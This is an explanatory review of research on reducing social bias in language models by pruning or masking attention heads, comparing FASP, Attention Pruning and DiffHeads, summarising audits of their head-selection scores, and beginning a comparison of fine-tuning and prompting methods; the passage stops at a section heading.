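In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that help a model recognise stereotypes. They trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model to pick out stereotyped sentences. They then gave each head a Shapley value, which is the average gain in accuracy when that head is added to a random set of others. Between 15% and 30% of the heads accounted for most of the accuracy. The paper covers six models, although Dartmouth's announcement, *Zeroing In On the Origins of Bias in Large Language Models*, gives the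 number as 60. Removing 62 heads from T5-base brought its StereoSet stereotype score within 0.11 of the ideal 50, with no loss in language modelling. But the researchers chose this result after testing many different numbers of removed heads, so some of the closeness to 50 may be luck. Pruning also lowered RoBERTa's score on RTE, a small test of logical inference, by 5.4 points.

### Measuring bias as a gap in toxicity

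FASP and Attention Pruning, the two main methods for pruning heads, let the model write freely and compare how toxic the text is for different groups, rather than using SEAT or StereoSet. The prompts come from HolisticBias, a dataset that Smith, Hall and colleagues built from nearly 600 descriptions of people along 13 demographic axes (*I'm sorry to hear that*, 2022). A typical sentence in the dataset combines a template ("I am a ..."), a descriptor such as "disabled" and a noun such as "parent" (*Multilingual Holistic Bias*, 2023).

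The model continues each prompt, and a separate BERT classifier rates the toxicity of the continuation from 0 to 1. In the version that Dasu and colleagues use, the bias score is

bias = Σ |T_g − T|,

where T_g is the average toxicity for subgroup g, T is the average of those averages, and the sum runs over all the subgroups. For example, suppose five subgroups have average toxicities of 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.40. The overall average is 0.30, the distances from it are 0.10, 0.08, 0, 0.08 and 0.10, and the bias is 0.36. Because this is a sum, an axis with more subgroups will tend to have a higher score, so the scores for race and age are not comparable.

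Zayed and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which adds up the distances for each prompt before averaging over prompts. This can raise the score but never lower it, because chance differences between continuations count as bias instead of cancelling out.

The "gender bias" in both studies mainly concerns gender identity rather than differences between men and women. Zayed and colleagues list the subgroups as binary, cisgender, non-binary or gender-nonconforming, queer and transgender, so a model could get a perfect score even if it described every nurse as a woman.

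The score also falls if a model becomes less toxic about every group. If all five averages in the example dropped by a quarter, the bias would go from 0.36 to 0.27, even though the model would still be twice as toxic about the worst-treated group as about the best-treated one. Zayed and colleagues also acknowledge that the toxicity classifier may be biased or wrong.

### FASP removes one head at a time

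FASP, short for fairness-aware structured pruning, needs no training. It has four steps:

1. Remove one head, measure the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, and put the head back. Repeat for every head.
2. Protect the heads whose removal hurts perplexity most. The protected share, γ, was 30% in five of the six models that Zayed and colleagues tested and 60% in the other.
3. For each unprotected head h, compute z(h) = bias with h − bias without h. A positive value means that removing the head reduces bias.
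4. Remove the heads with the highest z, up to a chosen share α of all the heads in the model.

In GPT-2, with γ at 30% and α at 10%, this means protecting 43 heads and cutting 14 of the other 101.

Unlike the BiasScore for neurons, z has a sign and measures an effect on the model's writing, so FASP can distinguish heads that add bias from heads that reduce it. But the last step doesn't require z to be positive, so if α is large enough, FASP runs out of heads that add bias and starts removing heads that reduce it. Zayed and colleagues also point out that someone could reverse the procedure to make a model more biased.

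Zayed and colleagues report that FASP reduced gender bias by amounts ranging from 8% in Llama 2 to 39.5% in one of two GPT-Neo models. They compared it with pruning by weight size, by gradients, at random, by perplexity alone and by bias alone. FASP was the only method that consistently reduced bias without a large rise in perplexity.

Choosing heads by bias alone usually gave the lowest bias scores but often damaged the model's language. After this kind of pruning, GPT-2 continued a prompt about a demisexual boy with a rambling sentence that ended "put one of the things out for me". The classifier gave that sentence a toxicity score of 0.01. Protecting some heads from removal is meant to prevent this damage to the model's language.

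The researchers also checked whether the same heads matter for different kinds of bias. For each of five biases, they listed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the largest effect. One head was on all five lists and another was on four. This overlap is fairly weak evidence, because if the lists were random, about one head would be on four of them, and there would be about a 5% chance of a head being on all five. Correlations within three small models are better evidence, since heads that raised one bias tended to raise the others too. Religion was the exception, with no correlation or a slightly negative one in some models. Pruning DistilGPT-2 for gender bias made its religion bias slightly worse.

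### Two safe cuts can fail together

FASP tests heads one at a time but removes many at once. This is a problem if two heads can each compensate for the other's removal, as in this invented model with four heads.

| Heads removed | Bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 20.0 |
| A | 0.34 | 20.1 |
| B | 0.33 | 20.1 |
| C | 0.36 | 20.3 |
| D | 0.39 | 26.0 |
| A and B | 0.42 | 55.0 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 20.5 |

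Suppose FASP protects one head and removes two. It protects D, because removing D raises perplexity most. Of the other three, it removes A and B, which have the largest effects on bias (0.06 and 0.07). If the effects added up, the bias would fall to 0.27 and the perplexity would be 20.2.

But heads A and B both carry the topic of the sentence forward, so the model can stay on topic without one of them. Removing both makes it drift off topic, raises its perplexity to 55, and leaves it producing stock phrases about whichever group the prompt mentions. Removing B and C would have been much better, but FASP would never choose that pair because removing C alone looks less useful than removing A alone.

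Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of single heads are not additive, but they defend the shortcut as practical. The alternative is slow. According to Dasu and colleagues, one measurement of bias and perplexity on Llama-2-7B takes about 13 minutes on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, testing each of its 1,024 heads separately would take about nine days. Testing every pair would take about 13 years, and a useful cut may involve dozens of heads.

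### Attention Pruning searches for combinations

Dasu and colleagues avoid this by training small networks to predict the results. They represent each possible cut as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per head and a 1 for each head removed. For Llama-2-7B there are 2^1024 such strings.

One method first removes random sets of attention heads, up to a tenth or a fifth of the total, and records the bias and perplexity of each pruned model. For Llama-2-7B, it does this 27,493 times. It then trains one small network to predict bias from which heads are removed, and another to predict perplexity. A prediction takes about a third of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a search can check almost 3,000 combinations per second.

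The search method is simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. It looks for a string s with a low cost:

cost(s) = ε × predicted bias + (1 − ε) × predicted perplexity.

Both predictions are on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε sets how much bias matters relative to perplexity. The search starts from a random string and flips one digit at a time, which either removes a head or puts one back. It keeps any change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that gradually falls.

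With T at 0.05, for example, the search would accept a change that raises the cost by 0.02 about 67% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time with T at 0.005. Accepting such changes early on lets the search leave a combination that no single flip would improve. After three hours, the researchers take the best string, remove those heads from the real model, and measure the result.

Because of that last measurement, errors in the predictions can't inflate the reported results, though they can lead the search to choose worse heads. For Llama-2-7B, the bias predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0046, so it was typically off by about 0.07, nearly as large as the total reduction in bias on that model (0.084). Some of the error is noise in the data, since each measurement used only a sample of the prompts.

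One odd result suggests that the predictor's errors matter. When Dasu and colleagues had the search minimise only predicted bias, Llama-2-7B ended up with a bias of 0.370, higher than the 0.317 it reached when the search also considered perplexity. They suspect a complex relationship between bias and perplexity in this model, but a predictor that is wrong about some unusual combinations of heads would produce the same result.

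The method also takes much more compute to set up than FASP. Collecting the data and training the predictors for Llama-2-7B took about 1,900 GPU hours, while FASP would need about 220 at 13 minutes per head.

### Results on six models

Dasu and colleagues ran both methods on the six models from the FASP study. Each cell shows the gender bias score, then the perplexity. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Untreated | FASP | Attention Pruning | Random pruning |
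|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54,336,832 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
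| Llama-2-7B | 0.400 / 6.78 | 0.342 / 6.78 | 0.316 / 7.22 | 0.377 / 9.50 |

Attention Pruning reached a lower bias than FASP on five models, and a lower perplexity on four of them. The largest relative reduction was on GPT-J-6B, where bias fell by 41% and perplexity rose by 13%. On Llama-2-7B, bias fell by 21% and perplexity rose by 6%. FASP reduced Llama-2-7B's bias by only about 15% but left its perplexity unchanged, so it is the better choice for someone who doesn't want to risk the model's other abilities.

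The advantage over FASP is smaller than it appears in the table. For each model, the researchers used the FASP setting with the lowest bias, regardless of its perplexity. FASP might have compared better on perplexity if it had removed fewer heads. On GPT-2, the two methods differ by 0.015 in bias, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.02 for each method across three runs. The result on GPT-Neo-1.3B is much clearer, with a difference of 0.054 and little variation between runs.

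Random pruning did surprisingly well on the smaller models. In GPT-2, it achieved 83% of FASP's reduction in bias, with slightly lower perplexity. This was the best of several random cuts, so a typical one would do worse. Even so, the drop from 0.402 to 0.270 isn't good evidence that FASP found the heads responsible for bias in GPT-2. The evidence is stronger for the three largest models, where random pruning achieved between 19% and 37% of Attention Pruning's reduction. A matched control would test this better than the best of several random cuts of varying size.

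### Cutting for gender also lowered other scores

Dasu and colleagues then tested the models they had pruned for gender on four other kinds of bias, without making any further cuts. All 24 scores fell. These are the results for the two largest models:

| Kind of bias | GPT-J-6B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.496 → 0.369 | 0.458 → 0.385 |
| Nationality | 0.258 → 0.201 | 0.252 → 0.217 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.614 → 0.471 | 0.612 → 0.490 |
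| Age | 0.069 → 0.024 | 0.057 → 0.033 |

The reduction of up to 65% highlighted in the paper is for age bias in GPT-J-6B, where the score was already close to zero and fell by only 0.045. The four kinds of bias also do not include religion, the exception in the FASP study.

These results could mean that the same heads produce many kinds of bias. They could also mean that the pruned models write less toxic text about everyone, which would shrink every gap. The researchers' tables report the gaps but not the average toxicity, so the two explanations can't be separated. In GPT-J-6B, the scores for race, nationality and orientation fell by 22% to 26%, compared with 41% for gender, which would fit a general drop in toxicity plus an extra effect on gender. In Llama-2-7B, the score for orientation fell by almost as much as the score for gender, 20% against 21%, so there is less sign of an extra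 effect on gender.

A general drop in toxicity would be welcome in most products, but it would not make a model treat groups more equally in other ways, such as in the prices it suggests to sellers with different names.

### The lowest bias score came from a broken model

The lowest bias in the main comparison was 0.168, for GPT-Neo-125M after random pruning, but the pruned model's perplexity was about 54 million. A model that gave each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The pruned model's perplexity was about a thousand times higher, which means it was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

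This pruned model scored well on bias because the classifier rates gibberish as low in toxicity, so when the continuations are gibberish for every group, the gaps between groups are small. Dasu and colleagues note that meaningless text has low bias by default. Two other pruned versions of GPT-Neo-125M followed the same pattern. Pruning by the size of the weights gave a bias of 0.193 with a perplexity of about 5 million, and a search that minimised only predicted bias gave 0.196 with a perplexity of about 20 million. All three broken models had lower bias scores than the best working model, which scored 0.221.

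Broken models don't always score this well. GPT-Neo-1.3B had a bias of 0.384 after pruning by weight size, even though its perplexity was over 50,000. A broken model can have almost any bias score, so the score means little without evidence that the model still writes sensible text.

Perplexity is good for detecting a collapse like this but less useful for milder damage. A head that carries the group word forward may also help the model respond to what a person has said about themselves. If a model stopped responding to the word "disabled" in "I am a disabled parent", its toxicity gap would shrink and its perplexity on Wikipedia text might hardly change, but it would give worse answers to a disabled parent who asked for advice. In Dartmouth's announcement, the researchers similarly note that a patient's age or gender can matter for a medical diagnosis, and they suggest choosing the stereotype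 data to suit each use.

### Newer models

The six models in the table date from 2019 to 2023. Dasu and colleagues presented Attention Pruning at a software engineering conference in April 2026, but the newest model they tested was Llama 2. They reasonably chose the same models as the FASP study to make the comparison fair. As a result, it is unclear how well either method works on current models, most of which have had much more training to be helpful and avoid offensive text.

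Chat training may leave less bias for pruning to remove. Yang, Duan and colleagues measured a SEAT bias of 0.27 in Llama-2-7B and 0.18 in its chat version, which also had far fewer heads with high bias scores. They did not prune either model.

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) continues the work on heads, and *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines whether head scores can identify the source of bias at all.

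In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) tried the Shapley method on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model. He trained a classifier to recognise stereotyped sentences from the heads' outputs, which it did with 80% accuracy on Llama. He then ranked the heads, and within the top tenth he ranked the individual numbers that make up each head's output. Removing about 5% of these numbers from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing the top-ranked numbers in the models themselves lowered their stereotype scores on StereoSet only slightly, from 58.22 to 57.68 for Llama and from 55.97 to 55.85 for GPT-2.

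D'Souza suggests that the model holds many copies of the same information, so other parts compensate when heads are removed. In GPT-2, a classifier could pick out the stereotyped sentence 73% of the time from the word vectors alone, before any head had processed them. His result also fits a simpler explanation, that the method selects heads for recognising stereotypes, which is different from preferring them.

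Shapley values did poorly here as a way to choose what to cut, but this result is weaker evidence about FASP, which removes whole heads and chooses them by their effect on the text the model generates. Testing each of Llama 3.2 1B's 512 heads would take less than five days on one graphics card, even at the speed of the much larger Llama-2-7B.

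## Do the selected parts really carry bias?

A model's bias score can fall after researchers switch off a few attention heads even if those heads don't carry the bias. Suppose a model replies "Men" when asked whether men or women are more trustworthy. The model may rely on a head that copies one of the two options from the question into the answer, and it would need the same head to choose between iron and cotton when asked which is heavier. Without that head, it might give fewer biased answers only because it picks an option less often.

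*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a paper on how to test claims about attention heads, draws the same distinction. Evidence that a model needs a component for some behaviour does not show what information the component carries. S.M Seefat Alam examined this problem in DiffHeads, a recent method for removing bias heads.

### How DiffHeads chooses heads

Han, Song and colleagues present DiffHeads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Findings of ACL 2026). They asked eight models to choose between two groups, as in the question about trust. One version of each prompt told the model to answer directly without reasoning, and the other added "Let's think step by step". On average, 51.8% of the direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of the step-by-step ones.

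Another language model, Qwen-2.5-14B, judged the answers. Its instructions were to mark an answer as fair if the model refused to choose or gave a fair explanation, and as unfair if it picked a group or the answer contained unfair content. One answer marked unfair cited research showing that women more often take on caregiving, a claim about averages that a person might well accept. An "unfair" mark in this test therefore often means little more than that the model picked one of the two groups.

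Han and colleagues propose that direct answers depend on a few bias heads that stay mostly inactive when the model reasons first. To find them, they compute a score for each head h, separately for the fair and the unfair answers:

S_h = (1/|R|) × Σ max(0, o_r · v)².

Here R is the set of tokens in the answer, o_r is what the head adds to the residual stream at token r, and v is a reference direction computed from the answer's own tokens. A head scores high if it pushes the model toward the answer the model gave. For example, if o_r · v is 2, −1 and 1 at three tokens, the score is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1.67. The researchers standardise the scores within each layer, select heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and zero the output of those heads while the model runs.

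They compared this with masking random heads. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were unfair. In the two-message version, the user first asks who is more trustworthy, then names the groups in a second message.

| Model and format | Untreated | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one message | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one message | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
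| Llama-3.1-8B, two messages | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two messages | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

These are large reductions, and finding the heads took about six seconds. Llama lost 4.2 points on a maths test and 6.7 on a general-knowledge test, while Qwen lost about 2 on each.

The evidence that these particular heads produce bias is less clear. In an early experiment on Qwen, Han and colleagues masked the suspected heads and reported only the absolute change in unfairness, though they describe the change as an increase. Like the unsigned BiasScore of Martra and colleagues, this measure doesn't show whether a component makes the model more or less biased.

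### What the head scores follow

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam rebuilt the method on the same two models, using 60 questions and a role-playing prompt. Direct answers were again unfair more often than step-by-step answers (80% versus 22.5% on Qwen, and 77.8% versus 16.7% on Llama), so only the claim about the heads is in dispute.

The heads' scores might separate short answers from long ones rather than unfair answers from fair ones, because picking a group takes a few words while declining usually takes a sentence or two. Alam tested this by computing the same scores with the answers split by length instead of fairness, then comparing the two sets of scores across all the heads. The correlation was −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama, where −1 would mean that the heads most associated with unfair answers were exactly those most associated with short ones. Four further checks also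 supported the length explanation.

Alam then ran an experiment that ruled it out. The original data had few long unfair answers or short fair ones, so Alam added two prompts, one asking the model to choose and explain in detail and the other asking for one short sentence. The questions and the ten selected heads stayed the same. These are the correlations within each prompt:

| Prompt | Head score and answer length | Head score and "unfair" label |
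|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The middle column is strongly negative for one prompt and positive for another, but it should look similar for every prompt if the heads tracked length. With the short-sentence prompt, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score, though this is weak evidence by itself because nearly all of those answers were about ten tokens long. The comparison between prompts is more convincing, because scores were relatively high for both the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for the detailed explanations (about 165). Alam had predicted that length would explain the scores, and reports that the prediction failed.

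The best predictor was which of the four prompts the model had received. This explained 64% of the variance, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. DiffHeads compares fair and unfair answers that mostly come from different prompts, so a head that responds to the wording of the instruction could be mistaken for a bias head. In the Qwen data, 48 of the 57 unfair answers came from the direct prompt, and 31 of the 43 fair ones came from the step-by-step prompt.

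The fairness label still correlated with the score within every prompt, but this is not clear support for Han and colleagues, because the correlation may reflect whether an answer names a group rather than whether it is biased. With the short-sentence prompt, all 47 unfair answers named a group and 12 of the 13 fair ones did not. This is partly built into the labels, since an answer can only count as unfair if it names a group. The short refusals tended to say that the trait was "not determined by gender", without mentioning men or women. A head that helps the model write the word "men" would get the same scores as a head that makes it favour men, and no further analysis of these answers could distinguish them.

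Alam suggests collecting the data differently, for example by keeping the prompt the same for fair and unfair answers, or by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Contrastive prompt pairs solve the length problem, but only the group word differs within a pair, so a component that responds to the word itself will always stand out.

Alam also did not find the bias heads concentrated near the last attention layer, where Han and colleagues placed them in the original paper. In Alam's main analysis, the final four layers accounted for about 7% of the heads' preference for unfair answers in both models. An even spread across layers would give 14% in Qwen and 12.5% in Llama.

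### What happened when Alam masked the heads

A score could measure the wrong thing and still identify useful heads by luck, so Alam also masked the selected heads and tested the models on 80 new questions. The original paper does not specify which layer the reference direction v comes from, so Alam tried the final layer and, separately, each head's own layer. The two versions had only two of ten selected heads in common.

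| Model and reading of v | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |

The percentages leave out unclassifiable answers. In the first three rows, masking either made no real difference or made the model less fair. For Qwen with the own-layer reading, eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. Masking a comparison set of heads did change the models' behaviour, so the test could detect effects.

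The 12.7-point drop in the last row doesn't show that the model became fairer, because 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. Alam excluded every run where that share was above 20%. After masking, unfair answers fell from 51 to 32, but fair answers rose only from 21 to 23. Alam calls this breakage. An automatic check for repeated words and loops flagged only one answer, so some of the other unclassifiable answers may have been readable but unclear.

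### Counting broken answers

Leaving out the unclassifiable answers was the right choice, though it did not fully solve the problem. The effect of counting them as fair is clearest in an earlier test, where Alam masked random heads in Qwen and asked it 100 questions. Before masking, 98 answers were unfair. Afterwards, 80 were unfair, 2 were fair and 18 were unclassifiable. If those 18 are counted as fair, the unfair share appears to fall from 98% to 80%, but if they are left out, it is 80 out of 82, or 97.6%, which is practically unchanged.

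Many of the answers contained errors such as "People from the the north". The check flagged 34 of the 100 answers as degenerate, compared with none before masking. In an earlier version of the analysis, Alam had counted unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" and so mistaken broken answers for improvement.

This is a milder version of what happened to the randomly pruned GPT-Neo-125M, which had the lowest bias score in its comparison and could no longer write. It is harder to notice because most of the answers still look normal. The judge in the DiffHeads study could only answer "Fair" or "Unfair", so it had no label for broken text. Tests of maths, coding and general knowledge don't show how many answers to the bias questions were broken.

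### How much random heads can change

To see the effect of masking arbitrary heads, Alam masked ten random sets in each model, with the same number of heads from the same layers as the selected set. On Qwen, one set left 54 of 80 answers unclassifiable. The other nine gave unfairness rates from 64.1% to 100%, compared with 76.2% for the untreated model. On Llama, the eight usable sets gave rates from 60.3% to 88.6%. The selected sets that Alam compared with these random sets gave rates well within the range for each model.

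With a range this wide, a single random control is nearly useless. The selected Qwen heads, at 77.5%, would have looked much better than chance if compared only with the random set that scored 100%, and harmful if compared only with the one that scored 64.1%. Two of the random sets reduced Qwen's unfairness by a statistically significant amount, which none of the selected sets did.

The same numbers offer some support for DiffHeads, though. In the one-message test, Han and colleagues reported drops of 29 points on Llama and 21 on Qwen, while the best random set in Alam's test lowered the rate by about 12 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts. But if the original drops remain after a check for broken answers, they would be hard to attribute to a lucky choice of heads.

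Ten random sets are also too few to produce a p-value below 5%. With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so ten draws can't get below 1/11, or about 9%, even if the selected heads beat all of them. Twenty draws can reach 4.8%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test explanations of neural networks against random alternatives, because many methods produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights.

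### Masking heads or adding an instruction

Alam also compared masking with a much simpler treatment, an explicit instruction to be fair. Without either, Qwen gave unfair answers to 96.7% of 61 questions about protected groups. The instruction reduced this to 27.9%, with no broken answers. Masking the selected heads produced no measurable change, with a margin of error of 6.3 percentage points.

The starting rate was so high because the prompt gave the model an adversarial persona, which made it much more willing to pick a group. Removing the persona, without adding any instruction about fairness, lowered the rate to 18.0%. The fairness instruction may therefore have helped largely by cancelling the persona's effect, so the result doesn't show how well a fairness prompt would reduce bias in ordinary use.

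This measure of unfairness depends far more on the prompt than on the selected heads. On a separate set of 60 questions with a neutral prompt, Qwen gave only five unfair answers, too few to search for bias heads. A method that needs an adversarial persona to find bias heads may have little bias to remove from a model in normal use.

### How far the audit reaches

Alam used only 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original DiffHeads study, so he may have chosen worse heads. But the scores were very consistent between two halves of the data, with a reliability of about 0.95. The 80 test questions were also enough to detect an effect as large as the one Han and colleagues reported, since halving Qwen's unfairness rate would have changed about 30 answers.

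Other differences are harder to rule out. Alam ran both models with weights rounded to four bits to save memory, and did not check how this affected the head scores. Alam also replaced the original judge with a set of rules applied to the first 250 characters of each answer. These rules agreed with Alam's own judgments on 86.7% of 120 answers. The original paper doesn't state how many heads to mask, and one of its equations conflicts with a figure caption. Alam did not check either reading against the original code, so a third reading might select heads that work.

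The audit covers one method on two models. It did not test FASP or Attention Pruning, which choose heads by how removing them changes the model's output. Those methods don't need a score like S_h, although damage to the model can still look like an improvement in fairness. Alam explicitly does not claim that attention heads are free of social bias or that nobody could find it there.

Some studies have found more encouraging results with better controls. *BiasGym* (2025) first trains a known bias into a model and then looks for the heads associated with it. Zeroing these heads reduced bias more than zeroing heads found without this step. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compared its selected neurons in Llama-3.1 with 50 random selections. The selected neurons gave more balanced stereotype scores and better language modelling in every domain except profession. *Toward Localizing and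 Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) reports a smaller gap on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, in BERT, GPT-2 and distilled versions of both.

### Other evidence on selection

Alam's head scores are consistent, but a ranking can be very stable and still be wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings correctly identify which parts of a model matter for general language ability. They used different methods to rank the rows of the model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number in the matrix's output, and then zeroed the 30% that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking was right, the model should have lost little of that ability.

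On Llama-3.1-8B, ranking rows by their average activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (correlation 0.994), but zeroing the rows ranked as unimportant raised perplexity to about 140,000. Rankings from Integrated Gradients, the method behind the IG² score for bias neurons, were slightly less stable (0.965), but zeroing the rows they ranked as unimportant gave a perplexity of 98. This is another reason to doubt scores based only on activations, although it does not test bias directly.

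Their controls also show why the random parts should come from the same layers. The rows chosen by LRP, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer, gave a perplexity of 830. Random rows from the same layers gave a better score, 459, so LRP's large advantage over the activation ranking apparently came from choosing the right layers, not the right rows. The rows chosen by Integrated Gradients gave 98, far better than the 1,301 for random rows from the same layers. A control drawn from the whole model would not have shown this difference between the two methods.

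Components may also serve more than one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the larger components a model needs for one task overlap heavily with those it needs for others. Sets of neurons were more specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. If the same is true of bias, larger components such as attention heads are likely to be too general to target, and neurons too inconsistent.

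*GKnow* (2026) examines whether gender bias can be separated from factual knowledge about gender. Zeroing the neurons linked only to stereotypes was not enough to change the model's final predictions. The effect of removing parts can also depend on the tool that selects them. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) switched off features, which are activation patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model. Bias fell most with one collection of features and hardly changed with two others.

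D'Souza also zeroed highly ranked stereotype features one at a time, 100 each from attention heads, feed-forward outputs and word embeddings. No single removal lowered the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by more than 2.38%, and about half raised it. Features chosen without regard to the direction of their effect would probably split about as evenly.

### What a pruning study should report

Most of the necessary checks are cheap. Alam ran the whole audit on a free cloud graphics card, in an estimated 40 hours or less. Combining its recommendations with those in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a study that removes parts of a model to reduce bias should report:

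- **Other explanations for the score.** Researchers should rank the components again after splitting the answers by length, prompt wording or mention of a group. If the rankings match, they need an experiment that separates the explanations, because the correlation of −0.950 pointed to the wrong one.
- **A range of random controls.** At least 20 random sets, with the same number of components from the same layers, show how much any removal can change the result.
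- **Broken answers.** The study should count them on the bias questions themselves, before and after the removal, and say whether the bias score includes them.
- **A second measure of bias.** If the same judge both selects the heads and grades the result, a flaw in its definition of "unfair" affects both steps. Yang, Duan and colleagues avoided this by testing their heads on a separate measure.
- **A comparison set that does have an effect.** Without one, a failure to reduce bias could mean that the code never switched anything off. This happened twice during Alam's audit, and those runs had to be repeated.
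- **The full selection rule.** This includes the number of components, the layer that supplies any reference direction, and the results under other reasonable settings.
- **The effect of a plain instruction.** The same model should answer the same questions with nothing removed and a request to be fair in the prompt.

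## How do fine-tuning and prompting reduce bias, and which does better on the same test?

In Alam's audit, an instruction to be fair reduced unfair answers far more than masking attention heads did, though the starting prompt was unusual. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *BiasFreeBench*, running four prompting methods and four training methods on the same questions, and concluded that prompting generally works better. Much of that result depends on how they asked the questions and what they counted as a fair answer.

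### Training on better answers

Researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences, on older models such as BERT and GPT-2. The comparison of eight methods does not include it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make the desired answer to a prompt more likely. Xu and colleagues took their examples from StereoSet. In one, the model learns to follow "The physicist was getting ready to go to work" with "She is a young woman with perfect vision." StereoSet also has a stereotyped continuation about an older white man with glasses, but SFT doesn't use it.

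Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses both continuations. For a prompt q, let r_w be the preferred response and r_l the one to avoid. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(r_w|q) / π_ref(r_w|q)) − log(π(r_l|q) / π_ref(r_l|q)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same response. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original because smaller changes are enough to lower the loss.

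At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the "she" sentence and halves that of the stereotyped one. The bracket is then 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it also falls if both sentences become less likely, as long as the probability of the stereotyped one falls by a larger factor. The model may then become more likely to produce answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

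Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) doesn't give the model answers to copy. Developers first train a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. The language model then writes its own answers, and training favours those with a high value of

reward − λ × cost,

where λ rises when the average cost goes over a set limit. In an invented example, a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Naming a person anyway has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while saying "it isn't possible to tell" has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, naming someone wins by 1.5 to 1. With λ at 1, declining wins by the same margin.

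The task vector method makes a copy of the model more biased and then moves the original in the opposite direction. Researchers fine-tune the copy on stereotyped answers, subtract the original weights from the copy's weights, and subtract that difference from the original. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.53 in the biased copy, the debiased model gets 0.47. The difference contains everything that changed during the fine-tuning, which can include a lot besides bias. (One passage in the paper has the copy learning from anti-stereotyped answers, but this contradicts the paper's own description and would make the method increase bias.)

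Martra and colleagues object to fine-tuning partly because it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of knowledge from earlier training. This objection applies to the task vectors here, which come from full fine-tuning. The risk is lower for SFT and DPO because Xu and colleagues used LoRA for both, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them.

### Four ways to prompt

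One BBQ question describes two people who share an office. One jogs after work and the other uses a wheelchair. Asked which of them is productive, Llama-3.1-8B picks the jogger. Xu and colleagues tried four ways to prevent answers like this:

- A warning at the end of the question tells the model to watch out for a kind of bias, such as disability bias. The paper calls this self-awareness.
- A revision prompt lets the model answer, then asks it to recheck the answer, remove any bias and answer again (self-reflection).
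- Question rewriting asks the model to reword the question so that it won't lead to a biased answer. The model then answers the new version in a fresh session (self-help).
- Step-by-step reasoning asks the model to think through how to answer without stereotyping before it gives its answer (chain of thought).

These methods need no training, but they use more tokens for every answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain BBQ questions and answers totaled about 1.0 million tokens. The warning raised this to 1.2 million, step-by-step reasoning to 2.2 million and question rewriting to 6.9 million. Revision took 1.6 million, though this figure apparently excludes tokens the model reads a second time.

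### Results on BiasFreeBench

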